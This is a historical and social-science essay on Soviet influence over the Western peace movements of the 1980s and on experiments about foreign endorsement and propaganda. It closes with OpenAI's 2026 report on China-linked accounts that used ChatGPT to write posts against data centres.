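Eastern governments could influence Western campaigners without secret funding, by deciding whom to let in. Activists who kept quiet about dissidents could meet officials, visit factories and come home with evidence that dialogue was working, while those who raised human rights might not get another visa. East Germany banned Einhorn and John Sandford, an END member who had written a critical report on East Germany's official peace movement. When Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) put the two on its lists of delegates, the East Germans made clear that they would rather have no meeting at all.

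Berger and LaPorte found in the Stasi's files that it hoped to weaken END by using CND activists who preferred to keep peace and human rights separate. The most prominent person with this view was Bruce Kent, CND's general secretary, who argued that the peace movement should not double as a human rights movement. In 1983 he led a group to East Berlin for talks with the official Peace Council. Stasi officers counted him among the forces in CND closest to their government's position. Pettitt and Cutler remember him reprimanding them after the scene in Moscow.

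Kent's position can be explained without manipulation. He thought preventing nuclear war was more urgent, and that Eastern governments already supported some Western demands, such as a test ban. He also criticised the SS-20 and the invasion of Afghanistan, and supported conscientious objectors in the East. The Stasi was using an existing disagreement, but a host government that favoured one side could make that side look more productive than it was.

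Historians disagree about how much influence communists had inside CND. Nehring and Ziemann write that a majority in CND refused to seek contact with independent Eastern groups, and they blame traditional Marxists and Communist Party members for this. They conclude that communist influence was much greater in Britain than in West Germany. Berger and LaPorte report that communists made up 0.3 percent of CND's members in 1985. Joan Ruddock, a Labour supporter, easily beat a communist for the chair in 1981, and in 1985 the communist candidate, Vic Allen, came last of five. Allen also passed information to the Stasi.

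Both accounts can be true if a few committed people had more say in committees than in elections, but the election results make the stronger claim doubtful. Members who would not vote for communists presumably did not take instructions from them on whom to meet in Prague, and many simply agreed with Kent. The Stasi had informants inside CND and END who reported on plans and visitors, but they did not make END any friendlier to East Germany.

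END eventually compromised. It kept its dissident contacts but agreed to talk to the official peace committees too and invite them to conventions as "guests". Of its five country groups, those for the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia still refused all contact with officials, while those for Hungary and East Germany thought talking might help. At the 1984 convention in Perugia, the few dissidents whose governments had let them travel reminded their Western friends that the official guests represented dictatorships that were imprisoning people like themselves.

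## Whether Soviet efforts changed the protests or the policies that followed

If Soviet help greatly strengthened the Western protests, countries that received more of it should have had larger protests and more hesitant governments. The evidence for either pattern is weak. Italy's communists were quarrelling with Moscow, yet the October 1981 march in Rome was nearly as large, relative to population, as the one in Bonn. Of the major decisions between 1978 and 1983, only President Carter's refusal to produce the neutron bomb gave Moscow everything it wanted, and both Carter and Chancellor Schmidt had other reasons for their part in that decision.

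### Communist parties and the size of the protests

Wettig makes the most direct claim about differences between countries. He writes that Italy and France stayed quiet because their communist parties, which had fundamental differences with Moscow, gave the protests no organisational or financial support. He adds that the campaign in West Germany and the Netherlands did better than Moscow had expected.

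The table lists the marches of autumn 1981 alongside each country's population and the position of its communist party. The crowd figures are rough, so small differences mean little.

| Country | Missiles planned | Communist party | Largest march | Marchers per 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 48 cruise | Tiny, took Soviet guidance | 400,000 (Amsterdam) | 28 |
| Belgium | 48 cruise | Small, divided over Moscow's line | 200,000 (Brussels) | 20 |
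| Britain | 160 cruise | Tiny | About 250,000 (London) | 4 |
| West Germany | 108 Pershing II, 96 cruise | Tiny, directed from East Berlin | 250,000 (Bonn) | 4 |
| Italy | 112 cruise | Very large, at odds with Moscow | 200,000 (Rome) | 4 |
| France | None | Large, held its own rallies | Poor turnouts | Very few |

Wettig is wrong about Italy on both counts, because the protests were large and the communists helped to organise them. The cruise missiles for Italy were to go to Comiso, a town in Sicily. Anarchists who campaigned there complained, in The Anarchist Library's *The struggle against the Cruise missile base in Comiso 1981–83*, that the Communist Party could bring 100,000 people to a demonstration by providing buses from all over the country. They had no reason to flatter the party, since they thought such marches let people vent their anger without affecting the base. The CIA and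 its partners noted in May 1982 that the party was opposing the missiles more and more aggressively, though they doubted that it would fully endorse Moscow's position.

Lomellini's *Under attack* raises the possibility that the party even used the issue to distance itself somewhat from Moscow. Italy does not show what protest looked like without Soviet money, because Moscow was still paying the party. But a communist party could evidently help draw large crowds to protests while defying Moscow on other questions.

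The French case contradicts Wettig in a different way. The Communists were the only French party to organise public rallies against the missiles, and few people came. Part of the reason is surely that France was to host no missiles, so opponents had no base at home to blockade. France also had its own nuclear weapons, and President François Mitterrand strongly supported NATO's plan. Yet French opinion was not very different from opinion elsewhere. In February 1982, 30 percent of the French opposed the missiles unconditionally, compared with 36 percent of the British.

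Britain is the strongest evidence against the idea that the size of the protests depended on communists. Its march was as large for its population as West Germany's, although very few of CND's members were communists. The British campaign instead had the support of the Labour Party, which officially wanted nuclear weapons off British soil.

Whether a country was to host the missiles explains the pattern of protest better than communist support does, but not perfectly. All five host countries had marches of 200,000 or more, while France, which was not a host, did not. But the June 1982 protest in New York's Central Park drew 750,000 people by the count in The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War*, or 500,000 by lower estimates, even though the missiles were not going to be stationed in the United States. Hansen (2016), in *Abschied vom Kalten Krieg?*, suggests that protest was especially loud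 in West Germany because that country felt the division of Europe most. This may well explain why a million people protested there in 1983, but not why the Dutch and Belgian marches of 1981 were so much larger relative to their populations.

Six countries are too few to separate these causes, and the Netherlands still fits Wettig's account because it had an obedient communist party and an enormous march. We also can't tell from the comparison whether communists influenced the slogans, since they could have kept mention of the SS-20 off the posters in Bonn without attracting more marchers.

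### How the offer of talks changed opinion

Opposition to the missiles depended heavily on the question. Most people usually opposed them when asked a simple question. Polls cited by the CIA and its partners also gave people the option of accepting the missiles if arms talks were under way or had failed. In February 1982, 39 percent of West Germans opposed the missiles unconditionally, and 41 percent accepted them on that condition. The British figures were 36 and 41 percent. In the Netherlands in December 1981, 52 percent opposed the missiles unconditionally, and 40 percent accepted them conditionally.

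Outright opponents were therefore a minority in West Germany and Britain and a majority in the Netherlands. Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, writes that West Germans overwhelmingly accepted the missiles in 1983, while other accounts report stable majorities against them. Historians can disagree partly because someone who disliked the missiles but would tolerate them if Moscow refused a deal could be counted as either accepting or opposing them.

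NATO's offer of talks was thus very valuable politically, even if some Western officials expected the talks to fail. About two fifths of people in these countries had given a conditional answer, and Moscow might have won many of them over with a concession that looked serious. By refusing to give up its SS-20s, it helped to meet their condition for accepting NATO's missiles, though some of them would no doubt have blamed Washington for the talks' failure. The offer did not stop opposition from growing. Unconditional opposition in Britain and West Germany had risen in the six months before the February polls, even though the talks had begun and Reagan had proposed the zero option.

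In Belgium, more than 70 percent of people opposed the new missiles when a survey question left out the Soviet ones, and 52 percent did when it mentioned them. This drop of nearly 20 points suggests that leaving the Soviet SS-20 out of a petition, as the organisers of the Krefeld Appeal did, could add a fair number of signatures. But people may not sign petitions the way they answer surveys, and by 1983 any West German who read a newspaper had heard of the SS-20.

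### The neutron bomb

The campaign against the neutron bomb is the best candidate for a Soviet success. Moscow wanted to keep the warhead out of Europe, and in April 1978 Carter decided not to produce it. Four years later, American analysts called the campaign "highly successful" and noted that Moscow had fairly easily turned the same assets against the new missiles.

Carter's own moral doubts are one rival explanation. Another is that Carter wanted the Europeans to commit themselves first, and Schmidt's West German government may have been quietly working for delay. *The zero option and NATO’s dual-track decision* cites research on this by the historian Andreas Lutsch. On this account, Schmidt's government preferred longer-range missiles and wanted to be able to postpone the neutron bomb indefinitely without openly opposing it, and it succeeded while appearing to agree in principle.

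If this is right, Carter's decision looks less like a concession to protesters. But the protests may help explain why Schmidt would want a delay and want to hide it. Egon Bahr had attacked the weapon in the Social Democrats' own newspaper. Schmidt would have angered much of his party by openly welcoming the warhead, and angered Washington by openly refusing it. The protests therefore probably contributed to the outcome. How much Soviet efforts contributed is harder to judge, because Dutch communists started one of the largest campaigns, but most of the cause's political influence came from churches and Social Democrats.

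The decision had a clearer effect on Moscow. According to Wettig, it seemed to prove that many Westerners would answer such an appeal and that their governments would then give way. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Brezhnev did not believe NATO would deploy its own missiles in response to the SS-20.

### The West German election and the missiles

West Germany mattered most, because it was to receive all the Pershings. Moscow wanted a government in Bonn that would refuse them, and for a time events seemed to favor this, as the Social Democrats increasingly turned against their own chancellor, Schmidt. He badly wanted a deal that would make the missiles unnecessary, and hoped the Kremlin would make a concession to help keep the Christian Democrats out of power. Wettig says Soviet leaders saw no reason to help, because they expected "peace forces" to take over when Schmidt fell. The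 head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency also overestimated the pressure on Bonn, predicting in May 1982 that Schmidt would probably agree to postpone deployment.

The Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl replaced Schmidt as chancellor in October 1982. *Arbeit am Konsens im Streit um den Frieden* (Gassert, 2012) treats the missile dispute as one cause of the change of government, although historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the coalition's quarrel over economic policy. Kohl won the March 1983 election after promising to carry out NATO's decision.

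That result doesn't prove that voters wanted the missiles. Nehring and Ziemann point out that elections are rarely about a single issue, and the Greens entered parliament for the first time with 27 seats. But it was bad for Moscow. If Soviet efforts helped turn the Social Democrats against Schmidt, they helped replace a chancellor desperate for a compromise with one more willing to do without it.

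The Soviet leadership next assumed that so much resistance would make it impossible for Kohl to deploy the missiles. It threatened unspecified countermeasures and a "new ice age". The Bundestag approved deployment on 22 November 1983, having discussed NATO's decision 37 times. The government did not give way when protesters blockaded the missile sites and the defence ministry. Because of the blockades, helicopters had to bring in the first missiles, and for a while officials could reach the ministry only by air.

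Moscow's expectation that the protests would succeed may have hurt it more than the protests helped it. If Soviet leaders expected West Germany to cancel the missile deployment without getting anything in return, they had little reason to offer concessions at Geneva. Wettig's account of Soviet calculations supports this explanation, but Moscow may have held out simply because it valued the SS-20s or distrusted Reagan.

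### Delay in the Netherlands and Belgium

The Dutch and Belgian governments came closest to refusing the missiles, as Moscow wanted, but both eventually agreed to take them. Belgium did so in March 1985 and the Netherlands that November, nearly six years after NATO's decision to deploy them.

Protest is a very plausible cause of the delay. The Netherlands and Belgium both had coalition governments, and Dutch Labour and the Flemish Socialists opposed the missiles. More than half the public in each country also opposed them, even when pollsters mentioned the arms talks or the Soviet SS-20 missiles.

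Soviet help explains the delays less well, because they did not occur where Moscow's influence was thought to be strongest. American analysts rated its effect as strong in West Germany, which deployed on time, and small in Belgium, which hesitated for years. Czechoslovak officers claimed credit for the Belgian delay, but Belgian opinion and coalition politics explain it well enough without them.

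### The freeze in Congress

Soviet aims in the American freeze debate were less definite. Moscow praised the campaign and itself called for a freeze, but generally avoided endorsing particular American proposals. It would certainly have welcomed a halt to Reagan's weapons programmes.

The House of Representatives rejected the freeze by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. In May 1983, after Democrats gained seats in the midterm elections, the House passed an amended resolution by 278 to 149. The Republican Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a similar measure that October, so the freeze never became American policy.

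Public opinion explains the votes in favour of the freeze quite well. The Nation counts 36 wins in 39 freeze referendums in November 1982, a broader count than the usual 25 of 28. It also reports that the share of Americans who wanted a tougher line towards Moscow fell from 77 percent in 1980 to 44 percent in May 1982. The National Academies attributed the freeze's popularity to widespread frustration at the lack of progress in arms talks. The votes against the freeze owed much to Reagan, whose officials lobbied hard in both houses of Congress, as Wittner describes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*.

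The campaign's indirect effect on Congress was probably larger. The Nation quotes Barry Blechman of the Brookings Institution, who thought that politicians who had avoided arms control in 1980 were eager to show they supported it two years later. Members introduced bills to limit nuclear tests, space weapons and military spending. Few became law, but they made the administration keep explaining what it was doing about arms control.

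### What exposure and accusation cost

Soviet influence operations could damage the causes they were meant to help. The exposure of KGB contacts with Danish peace groups hurt such groups across Scandinavia, and the CIA and its partners judged that it had also discredited Soviet proposals for a Nordic nuclear-free zone. But a Soviet submarine ran aground in Swedish waters in October 1981, the month of the Danish expulsion. The grounding discredited the proposals too, so the Danish affair may have been only partly responsible.

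The West German movement also lost some support because of suspicion of communists. The country's trade union federation took up the peace issue partly to counter communist influence, and it banned official union representation at the Bonn rally of October 1981. Many young trade unionists still went, so the ban apparently kept few members away.

Reagan's accusation against the American freeze campaign did little visible harm. He made it on 11 November 1982, nine days after the referendums, so it could not have affected them. The House passed its freeze resolution six months later. According to The Nation, support for a freeze stayed high throughout and peaked at 86 percent. The accusation forced organisers to spend time defending themselves and cast suspicion on people such as Terry Provance. It may also have discouraged churches or donors who never explained why they stayed away, which polls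 about the freeze itself would not show.

The Danish revelations did more damage than Reagan's accusations, perhaps because the Danish authorities had named a diplomat and described his contacts, while Reagan named nobody. A small Danish peace group was also easier to discredit than a proposal that most Americans supported and several senators had sponsored.

### What brought about the INF Treaty

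The 1987 treaty is the main evidence both for the view that the protests eventually succeeded and for the view that NATO was right to ignore them. Some scholars argue that protest pushed Reagan into talks and gave Gorbachev some of his ideas. Their opponents argue that Moscow agreed to scrap its missiles only because NATO had deployed its own.

The strongest evidence that the protests influenced Reagan concerns the zero option, which he proposed on 18 November 1981, a few weeks after large marches in Europe. Wittner argues that the administration was adapting its policy to the antinuclear mood. According to The Nation, Michael Deaver, who managed Reagan's public image, said the proposal "was our response to the antinuke people". The History News Network reports that Richard Burt of the State Department had a drink with Mary Kaldor, a British peace activist, on the evening of the proposal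 and told her with a chuckle that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

Protest also seems to have affected when the two sides began arms talks. Miller, in *Nuclear Arms Control*, wrote at the time that strong antinuclear feeling in Europe had forced an early start to the INF talks, and thought the freeze might do the same for talks on long-range weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf later argued more generally, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), that protest has helped push American presidents towards arms talks.

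The zero option has other explanations. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, note that the West German government had pushed for it all along. They also summarise work by Beth Fischer, who argues that Reagan abhorred nuclear weapons and consistently wanted to abolish them. Neither point rules out an effect of protest. Schmidt was pushing for zero partly because much of his party would accept nothing else, and a president who already disliked nuclear weapons would have found the proposal easier to adopt. Deaver's and Burt's statements show that officials wanted to answer the protesters, but not that they expected Moscow to accept the proposal.

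The argument about Gorbachev involves fewer people. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, uses Soviet archives to trace contacts between Western scientists and peace researchers and their Soviet counterparts, as summarised in The Nation. One channel was the Palme Commission, a group of political leaders convened by the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. In 1982 it argued that a country should take its adversary's security into account when planning its own defence. Georgy Arbatov, a Kremlin adviser who took part, later wrote that this work greatly influenced his understanding of international politics.

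Another contact concerned the treaty itself. Gorbachev at first would not agree to mutual cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States halted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. The American scientists Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone urged him to drop this condition, arguing that the shield was unlikely to work and would be easy to counter. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov made a similar argument at a forum in Moscow in February 1987, with Gorbachev present. Gorbachev dropped the condition soon afterwards, and the treaty followed in December.

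This sequence is good evidence that the scientists' advice was useful to Gorbachev, but weaker evidence that he would have decided otherwise without it, because Soviet reformers had been pressing for change for years. It also has little to do with mass protests. Still, the influence ran from West to East, the opposite of what realists feared, and some of it passed through institutes and peace forums that the Soviet state had approved.

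One argument for deployment is that it gave Moscow more to gain from the zero option. In 1981 Moscow would have had to give up every SS-20 in return for missiles that NATO had not yet deployed and might never deploy. By 1987 the same deal would remove Pershings that were already in place and could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes. In his memoirs, Gorbachev wrote that by signing the treaty "we had literally removed a pistol held to our head". Kohl went further and claimed that without deployment there would have been no German unity and no collapse of the Warsaw Pact.

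Gorbachev's remark is strong evidence, since a Soviet leader had no obvious reason to praise NATO's missiles. But the Pershings alone did not produce a treaty. Moscow walked out of the talks in response to their arrival, and neither of the two leaders before Gorbachev accepted the zero option. According to The Nation, scholars who searched the Soviet archives found no panicked response to Reagan's military buildup. Moscow's position changed substantially only under Gorbachev.

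People with a stake in the answer have written much of this history. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that historians of Reagan play down the freeze movement, while its former members dominate the writing on the other side. The two explanations are compatible, since protest probably helped produce the offer that later became the treaty, and deployment gave Moscow a reason to accept it. If the protesters had stopped the missiles in 1983, Gorbachev would have had no American missiles to bargain away. He might have cut the SS-20s anyway, since he made large one-sided cuts in conventional forces in 1988, but there is no way to know.

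If Soviet money made the 1981 marches larger, it also helped prompt an American proposal that Soviet leaders hated at the time. That proposal eventually led the Soviet Union to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

West German opinion affected the treaty again at the very end. In the summer of 1987 Kohl wanted to keep 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles, which belonged to West Germany but carried American warheads. Moscow insisted on their removal. On 26 August Kohl agreed to give them up if the superpowers ratified and carried out the treaty. Gassert argues that he did so mainly because of opinion at home. His party had just lost votes in two state elections, 60 percent of West Germans wanted to abolish intermediate-range missiles, and a majority in parliament was forming against him. Activists were planning blockades for the autumn. Kohl also wanted Erich Honecker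 to visit, which Moscow would not have allowed if Kohl had insisted on keeping the missiles.

By then the peace movement was weak, and its Easter marches drew far fewer people than before. Wittner sees the change in opinion as a late victory for the movement, while Herf credits Gorbachev. The timing favours Herf, because West Germans' fear of the East stayed high through the years of front organisations and subsidised petitions, and fell after Moscow began to change its policy. In September 1983, 53 percent said they felt threatened from the East, and four years later 63 percent said there was no such threat. Still, the movement's years of making disarmament respectable probably made Gorbachev's offers easier to welcome.

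## Experiments on rival endorsement and foreign propaganda

Experimenters can show people the same proposal or protest and randomly vary who supports it. This is a small-scale substitute for rerunning the missile dispute without Soviet help to the protesters, which historians cannot do. The results bear on two assumptions behind the realist warning: that a rival's support helps an appeal, and that foreign propaganda changes people's opinions. The first assumption is usually wrong when people know about the support. As for the second, propaganda articles can persuade people who read them, but a detailed study of Russian messages on Twitter in 2016 found no measurable effect on opinions or votes.

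### A disarmament plan under three names

While Reagan was president, the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross and two colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers would first halve their long-range weapons, then give up all their nuclear weapons in stages by early in the twenty-first century. The interviewers told some people that the plan was Reagan's, some that it was Gorbachev's, and the rest that it came from unnamed strategy analysts. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, reports that 90 percent of those told it was Reagan's thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80 percent of those told it came from analysts and 44 percent of those told it was Gorbachev's.

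Ross calls this reactive devaluation, meaning that people think less of a proposal because an adversary has made it. Compared with attributing the plan to the analysts, attributing it to Gorbachev lowered its perceived fairness by 36 points, while attributing it to Reagan raised it by only 10. The question was about fairness, though, so some people who thought the plan favoured Moscow may still have wanted it.

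The plan was apparently Gorbachev's own, announced on 15 January 1986. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he hoped to revive the stalled arms talks and thought Reagan might accept the plan because Reagan also wanted a world without nuclear weapons. Adopting it also committed the Soviet military to very deep cuts. The pedestrians who distrusted the plan were therefore probably wrong about Gorbachev's intentions, but they could not have known that.

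Their suspicion may have been rational. An adversary knows things about its own weapons that the public does not, so its enthusiasm for a deal is some evidence that the deal favours it. Suppose one person's beliefs matched the survey averages, with an 80 percent chance that the plan was fair before hearing Gorbachev's name and a 44 percent chance afterwards. The odds of fairness would have fallen from 4 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1. To justify that drop, the person would have to think Gorbachev about five times as likely to offer the plan if it was unfair to the United States as if it was fair. Many Americans might have defended that figure after forty years of Cold War, but it is a strong inference to draw from a name when people can read the plan's terms.

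### Tests during real conflicts

Researchers used Israeli and Palestinian peace proposals to test the effect on people with more at stake. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real plan written by Israeli negotiators. Participants rated it lower if they thought it was Palestinian. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. Sympathisers abroad may react the same way. *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* describes an experiment in which pro-Israeli Americans thought a hypothetical plan was biased towards the Palestinians when they believed Palestinians had proposed it.

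The second study by Maoz and colleagues also found a division among Israeli Jews. Hawks thought a proposal from their own dovish government was relatively bad for Israel and good for its adversaries, just as Arab respondents thought it was bad for Arabs. Jewish doves did not share the hawks' view. Distrust of a proposal's author can therefore affect how people judge it within a country as well as between countries.

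A third study examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on its author. This could matter a good deal when the wording is loose. The American freeze resolution, for example, left the two governments to decide when and how to stop building weapons, so a suspicious reader could assume the version that suited Moscow best.

These studies mostly varied who was said to have written a plan. In the Western campaigns, Moscow usually supported demands that Westerners had signed, so experiments on endorsement are a closer match. In *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction to a Concession*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that their own side had offered. Some read that the Palestinians had accepted it, and others read that the Palestinians had rejected it. Those who read that it had been rejected thought better of the concession.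 This result is awkward for treaty negotiators, because a treaty requires the other side's agreement.

The most demanding test is *If They Endorse It, I Can't Trust It*. Haas and Khadka (2019) surveyed nearly 1,000 people in South Sudan in 2016, during a lull in the civil war between forces loyal to President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, and his former deputy Riek Machar, a Nuer. Interviewers read out six proposals from peace accords that both men had signed, including power-sharing and a unified army, and attributed them to Kiir, to Machar or to no one. People rated their support from one to five.

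Among the 491 Dinka and Nuer respondents, support fell sharply when the other group's leader endorsed the terms. An endorsement from their own leader made no significant difference. The drop in support seemed largest in communities that the other leader's side had attacked most violently. Endorsements also made no significant difference among the 330 Luo respondents, whose group had suffered similar levels of violence from both sides. The harm from an endorsement therefore seems to depend on how threatening people find the endorser, and someone who distrusts both governments equally may ignore what either says.

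The effect was probably weaker on Western protesters in 1982 than on the Dinka and Nuer, who were living through a civil war. Many West Germans had lost relatives in the war against the Soviet Union, but that war had ended almost forty years earlier. Officials are unlikely to be immune to the effect, however. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested several such biases, including reactive devaluation, and found that small groups were about as susceptible as individuals.

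The history of the freeze only partly fits these experiments. Brezhnev called for a freeze in May 1982, yet large majorities of Americans continued to support one. Perhaps few Americans noticed his statement, or perhaps support from Kennedy and Hatfield mattered more. Soviet leaders were cautious about endorsing particular American proposals, possibly because they foresaw how Americans would react, though they may have had other reasons.

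### Protests and candidates with foreign backing

People can like a proposal and still turn against the group that campaigns for it. In surveys summarised by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Dov Levin and a colleague tested this on about 2,600 Americans in August 2020 and a similar number of Canadians the following spring. All respondents read about a protest by 5,000 people against an oil pipeline that would run too close to a community's water supply. Some then read that intelligence agencies had found no foreign interference, while others read that the agencies were 75 or 100 percent certain that Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway had given the protesters money or training.

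News of foreign help reduced support for government concessions by about six percentage points in both countries. It raised support for police arresting protesters by about eight points in the United States and eleven in Canada. Some Canadians wrote that the protesters had committed treason. The effects did not clearly depend on which country had helped, whether it had given money or training, or whether the help had begun before or after the protests.

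People reacted this way partly because they doubted the protesters' commitment to their cause. The reaction was stronger among respondents who cared more about the environment, possibly because they felt betrayed. Foreign help damaged the group but did not change people's general views on environmental policy. Reagan's accusation likewise hurt individual freeze campaigners more than the freeze itself.

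The story in the survey may have made foreign help look worse than it often would, because the foreign agents in it wanted to sabotage North American oil production to benefit their own companies. A government that helped a campaign because it feared the same danger might provoke less anger. The survey did not test that case, which a sincere shared-risk appeal would depend on.

In a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, Asadzadehmamaghani argues that open diplomatic support hurts protesters mainly when they have also called for international help, because the call makes the government's claim that they are working with foreigners believable. An experiment with educated Iranians supported this. The Western marchers of 1981 generally had not asked Moscow for help, so on this reasoning Soviet praise would have hurt them less than asking for Soviet money would have.

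Party loyalty can also change how people react to foreign interference. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks asked Americans to imagine a foreign government taking sides in a presidential election. In some versions the government only endorsed a candidate, and in others it made threats or ran operations to help one side win. People condemned the interference more, and were keener to retaliate, when it favoured the opposing party. In the pipeline study, by contrast, those who cared most about the environment reacted more strongly than others. The difference may arise because a voter who dislikes foreign help for one candidate still has to consider the alternative, while an environmentalist can leave one protest group and support another.

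### How far propaganda changes minds

Participants in all these experiments were told about the foreign involvement. Covert propaganda is supposed to work because readers do not know its source, and it can be quite persuasive. In 2024 Josh Goldstein and colleagues published an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans, using six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran. Among people who had not read an article, 24 percent agreed with its main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who had. Among people who read versions written by GPT-3, an early language model, 44 percent agreed.

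That is a large effect, but the researchers gave each reader the article and asked for an opinion immediately afterwards. Outside an experiment, a propagandist also has to get people to read the article and remember it when they vote or sign a petition.

In a 2023 paper, Gregory Eady and colleagues combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users with records of the posts those users could have seen during the 2016 election campaign. Some of the posts came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran accounts posing as Americans. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans were exposed the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians. The researchers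 found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This study was observational, and people who followed the Russian accounts may have differed from others in ways the surveys missed. Many of those who saw the most posts already supported the side the accounts favoured, so there was little room to persuade them. The study did not measure the effect of the emails that Russian intelligence stole from Democrats and released during the campaign, which reached many more people through news coverage.

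It is also a poor guide to the Soviet campaign, because much of the help that historians have documented went to organisers. The German Communist Party's full-time staff and cheap leaflets could make it easier for people who already opposed the Pershing II to find and sign a petition, without changing anyone's mind about the missile. A study of changes in opinion would miss that effect. Realists therefore need evidence that outside help made the organisers more effective, but they do not need to believe that propaganda is very persuasive.

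### Secrecy and accusation

If open support from a rival puts people off, the rival has a reason to hide it. That would explain why Josef Weber kept the German Peace Union's name off the lease for the Krefeld forum. But hiding support creates the risk that someone will expose it.

Suppose secret help would raise public support for a campaign by two points, but exposure would instead lower it by six, roughly the loss of support for concessions in the pipeline study. The help would then benefit the campaign on average only if the chance of exposure was below one in four. The two-point gain is invented, and a rival might accept a higher chance of exposure if it mainly wanted to cause quarrels. Still, exposure harms the campaigners most, as Danish peace groups discovered when the public learned of their contacts with the KGB.

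A rival can also gain by acting openly once the public stops seeing it as a threat, as Gorbachev did with his offers in West Germany in 1987. The American pedestrians who rated a plan lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev might well have rated it more favorably a few years later.

False accusations can do harm too. Participants in the pipeline study believed, or at least went along with, what they read about the intelligence agencies' finding, and a government could try to get the same reaction by inventing one. Accusations outside an experiment are usually harder to sustain, because the accused can answer and journalists can ask for evidence. In 2019 a Belgian minister said the intelligence services had told her that outsiders were directing that year's climate protests. The services denied it, and she resigned. Levin's experiment did not include a denial, so its figures probably overstate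 the effect of a disputed accusation.

None of these experiments followed a campaign over several years. Most gave people a short text, named a supporter prominently and asked for a reaction within minutes. A person who signed the Krefeld Appeal might have learned about it from a pastor, discussed it at work and heard the charge of communist control many times. Repetition could have made the charge more damaging or led people to ignore it.

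### Race and shared danger in attitudes to AI

This kind of research offers less evidence about AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. Respondents who thought AI was beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Those who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

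One possible reason is that people who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also want their own army to have it. If so, warning the public about the danger could increase support for an AI arms race as well as for restraint. The survey cannot show whether this happens, because it compared people who already held different views without changing anyone's view of AI. People can also support military AI and still want a treaty that limits it.

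A direct test would describe AI to some people as a race between the United States and China and to others as a danger to both countries, then ask whether they support a pause. It would also need to ask some people about a pause by the United States alone and others about a verified treaty binding both countries. Some people in each group would also learn that the Chinese government supported the proposal. For an American pause, that news would mostly be a reason for suspicion. For a treaty, it would also be evidence that China might sign, and the experiment could show whether suspicion or that evidence mattered more to people.

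## Foreign influence in the American AI debate in 2026

In 2026 Americans argued about whether a foreign rival was behind a new protest movement against the data centres where companies train and run AI. In June OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published good evidence that people in China had secretly joined the debate, but found no sign that they had influenced it. Politicians and investors made bigger claims with weaker evidence. Very little of this concerned an AI pause, meaning a halt or slowdown in developing the most capable systems.

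### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned. OpenAI called the first group's work the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in simplified Chinese and hid their location because OpenAI does not offer its service in China. They asked for short English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, with comic strips and edited pictures to go with them. The message was that AI was pushing up household electricity bills.

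The posts drew on real news. For one comic strip, the operators used a regional newspaper's story about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. They told ChatGPT to present data centres as the source of the new demand and families as the people who would pay for it. Fake accounts posted the results on X beside links to genuine articles. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, although the campaign opposed data centres.

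OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, one of which explained how to build believable characters on Facebook, buy advertisements and keep spare accounts in case the platform closed some. Besides their work on American data centres, they tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

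The second group made cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and what it called American attempts to dominate technology. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and never the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Connected accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. OpenAI could not determine which institution these operators belonged to.

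OpenAI put both campaigns in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how widely they spread. The activity stayed on one platform, and most posts got little or no response. The company did not say how many accounts it had banned. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters on a call that the operators had tried to interfere in a debate that "existed already". Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) includes NPR's account of the call.

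OpenAI has some reason to exaggerate Chinese interference. It needs data centres, one of the campaigns had attacked it by name, and its report calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". Its finding that the interference failed is therefore fairly credible. Edward O'Malley's FBI testimony in 1982 was likewise detailed about what Soviet officers attempted and cautious about what they achieved. OpenAI's attribution to China is harder to check, because it relies partly on account data that outsiders cannot see.

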